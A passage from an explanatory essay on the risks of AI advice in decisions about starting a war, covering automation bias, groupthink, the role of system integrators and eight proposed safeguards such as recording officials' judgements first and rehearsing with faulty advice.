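Erskine worries that AI advice could make war seem more permissible than it is. The first danger is misplaced responsibility, in which leaders may come to feel that the machine has taken over part of a moral decision that remains theirs. The second is what she calls predicted permissibility, in which the system gives a single, confident answer to a question that should remain open, such as whether a war would be just. If many states relied on such answers, the international norms that restrain war could weaken.

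People also supply false certainty, which limits the argument about certainty. An estimate of a 70% chance of attack conveys more doubt than an official saying "we know they're coming". The aircraft test also gives little sign that people find machines uniquely persuasive. Cadets changed their answers after 6.5% of the AI's recommendations and 6.1% of the human analyst's, while the young public did so after 12.1% and 11.1%, respectively. The argument about responsibility is harder to dismiss, because the test didn't measure whether people felt less responsible for an answer once a machine had recommended it.

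Erskine recommends teaching leaders that the outputs are "data-driven guesses" from a system that doesn't understand war. She says designers should avoid giving the software a human personality and should build in reminders of its limits. She also wants governments to state explicitly that responsibility stays with political and military leaders and the relevant legislative bodies.

Poor AI literacy makes each of these dangers worse. CSET warns that language models can present false information confidently and invent justifications for it, which may make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation. This complicates the encouraging Israeli result on explanations. An explanation helps when it reveals something users can check, such as a dated satellite image, but a fluent one that only sounds expert could reduce their aversion to bad advice as well as good.

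The sociologist Jenny Davis wants experts in the subject, such as senior officers and intelligence specialists, to have the central role in the decision, with enough technical training to understand what the software does. She thinks technicians who know the software but not the rival are a poor substitute. She also wants the experts to keep training in their own field, because they could otherwise lose the knowledge they need to question the software's advice.

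Groupthink is the tendency of a close group to agree too early and stop looking for objections. Yee-Kuang Heng, who studies public policy at the University of Tokyo, fears an AI-enabled version in which a whole team accepts the system's recommendation. This can make the team less accurate even if the system is more accurate than any one adviser. If five advisers each judge correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote will be right 84% of the time. If all five instead follow a system that is right 75% of the time, the group will be right only 75% of the time. Real advisers share briefings and therefore mistakes, so they would gain less from voting, but a government still loses that smaller gain when they all repeat one output.

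Erskine and Davis add that deference can become an official procedure. For example, a ministry might cut the time for checking a warning from two hours to ten minutes because the system is usually right. New staff would then have no chance to apply the scrutiny that the experiments measure, however well trained they were. Erskine and Davis also expect systems trained on past data to make institutions slower to change. This is another reason to protect time for deliberation, as Renic advises.

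### The people between the software and the minister

In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) draw attention to the people who fit an AI system into an institution's existing work, whom they call integrators. Integrators tell developers what users need, train users to interpret the output, and keep the system running alongside other sources of intelligence. Few people notice them as long as they do the job well, and when a system fails, public debate tends to blame either the developers or the users who misread it.

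An integrator can prevent mistakes that neither of the other groups would see. Suppose the developers trained a model to predict attacks and, for sound technical reasons, counted border skirmishes as attacks. The minister reads "70% chance of attack" and imagines an invasion. The model and the minister's reasoning may both be good, and only someone who talks to both the developers and the minister is likely to notice that they mean different things by "attack".

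Müller and colleagues illustrate the role with codes in the Second World War. In 1942 American codebreakers wanted to confirm that the Japanese codeword AF meant the Pacific island of Midway. They sent out a false message that Midway was short of water, and the Japanese then reported that AF was short of water. The code failed because the people using it had kept the same word for the same place. Better training and rules might have prevented this.

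Advice on starting a war is harder to integrate than a code for secret messages, because its users may want only "the right advice" and nobody can replay history to see whether they got it. Users of a code know what they want from it, and they can discover that it has failed when the enemy acts on their messages.

Only a handful of leaders would use this system, so integrators couldn't show two versions of a screen to thousands of people and compare the results, as designers of ordinary software can. A leader could also overrule an integrator who wanted to replace a bold "70%" with a range, or dismiss one hired as an outside consultant. Müller and colleagues warn that such imbalances of power can lead integrators to keep quiet about risks. They recommend involving integrators before anyone builds the model, making training for the role mandatory, and requiring discussions between integrators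 and users throughout the system's life.

Their paper also rates the three groups on ten areas of responsible practice. Users do worst at understanding the outputs, using them properly and knowing the system's purpose, while developers and integrators both lack plans for a malfunction. The researchers based these ratings on their own consulting experience, not a survey. The ratings are still a useful reminder for an adviser to find out who the integrator is, what "attack" means in this system, and what the staff should do if it fails during a crisis.

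### Safeguards

The Australian National University briefs that Erskine compiled and the CSET papers recommend many safeguards, based mostly on argument. The Israeli study tested one of them, the use of explanations. The evidence for the eight safeguards below is indirect, and none of the experiments above compared a crisis staff that used one of these safeguards with a staff that didn't.

A simple precaution is to record each official's judgement before anyone sees the system's. This should reveal when officials have adopted the system's number instead of thinking independently. Suppose five officials put the probability of attack between 30% and 60%, then all move to about 70% after seeing the system's estimate of 70%. If the system showed them no new evidence, they moved only because of its number. Everyone in the aircraft test gave their own judgement first, and some still followed wrong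 advice, so the precaution isn't complete protection. The test can't show whether judging first helps, because no group saw the advice first.

Showing a range instead of a single figure guards against false precision. With the original losses, reinforcing is the best option across the whole range of 55% to 85%. If the threshold for striking were 69%, the same range would show that the best option depends on where the probability falls within it, which nobody has resolved. But a range could also cause needless delay. Friedman and Zeckhauser found that officials preferred to wait when analysts disagreed, even when little new information was to come. Staff should say what could narrow the range and by when.

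The screen should also display the losses used to rank the options, because otherwise leaders can mistake a political judgement for a prediction, as in the running example. A minister who could enter different losses would see at once whether the recommendation changed. No one has tested whether leaders under pressure would look at the losses.

To counter groupthink, Heng recommends a permanent "challenge function" that questions AI-assisted analysis, using habits and procedures the government builds before a crisis. The red team's low estimate before the bin Laden raid suggests that an assigned dissenter can usually find a lower number. The dissenter would be more useful if required to find something others can check, such as a missing option or two reports that rest on the same source.

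A second model can catch the first model's errors only if the two make different mistakes. A ministry can measure this on questions with known answers. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4% of questions. If both are wrong on 15%, the second model is wrong on three-quarters of the questions the first gets wrong. Models with independent errors may be hard to find. Sarah Logan, another contributor to Erskine's collection, points out that intelligence agencies can't easily examine the data behind commercial language models, and that English text from the internet dominates much of it.

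Limits on permitted use should stop staff from applying a system to questions it can't answer. CSET wants commanders to authorise a system for a particular time, place and context. In another policy brief, it recommends giving AI narrow questions, leaving the interpretation of an adversary's intent to people, and perhaps excluding AI from some areas altogether. Leaving intent strictly to people would exclude most machine estimates of whether a rival will attack, since they depend on intent. Analysts would supply that probability, and software could still count launchers and calculate the expected losses. This division of labour makes sense, but people's reliance on advice, which Horowitz and Kahn studied, would remain a problem for the tasks AI still did. Limits also work only if they are enforced, and the analyst in the Chinese ship incident needed nothing more than a chatbot.

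Rehearsals with wrong advice could expose both automation bias and algorithm aversion. A staff might face 20 exercises, five of them with a faulty recommendation. If the staff rejected all five but also rejected 12 of the 15 good ones, that would suggest algorithm aversion. The aircraft test shows that researchers can measure such errors, but it doesn't show that practice reduces them. Renic suggests using virtual reality to vary the speed of a decision and find the point at which people can no longer exercise meaningful control. CSET wants exams for operators involved in lethal operations, regular certification of units, and senior leaders who take part in testing. Leaders' attendance matters most, since a rehearsal with their deputies reveals little about how the leaders themselves would act.

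Reviews afterwards should keep staff from repeating errors. CSET recommends that an officer in each unit record system flaws and user mistakes, much as the armed services already report accidents. Deeks suggests using reviews of civilian casualties as a model. Reviewers of a war can't establish what would have happened otherwise, but they can find out whether officials saw the losses, ignored a dissenter or skipped a check. They should include near misses and good advice that leaders rejected, because staff who read only about disasters would learn to distrust the system every time. Erskine and Davis caution that reviewers can't audit every step inside a machine learning model, and the Pentagon's silence over Minab shows that a government may not publish reviewers' findings.

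All these checks take time. Osonde Osoba, who studies AI governance, describes a hypothetical case in which slow oversight weakens deterrence because a rival expects the government to respond too late. Eight safeguards that took 15 minutes each would take two hours, which a government under missile attack doesn't have. But a government can agree on the losses, compare the models, appoint the dissenter and hold the rehearsals long before a crisis, so that the officials' own estimates are the main thing left to collect during it.
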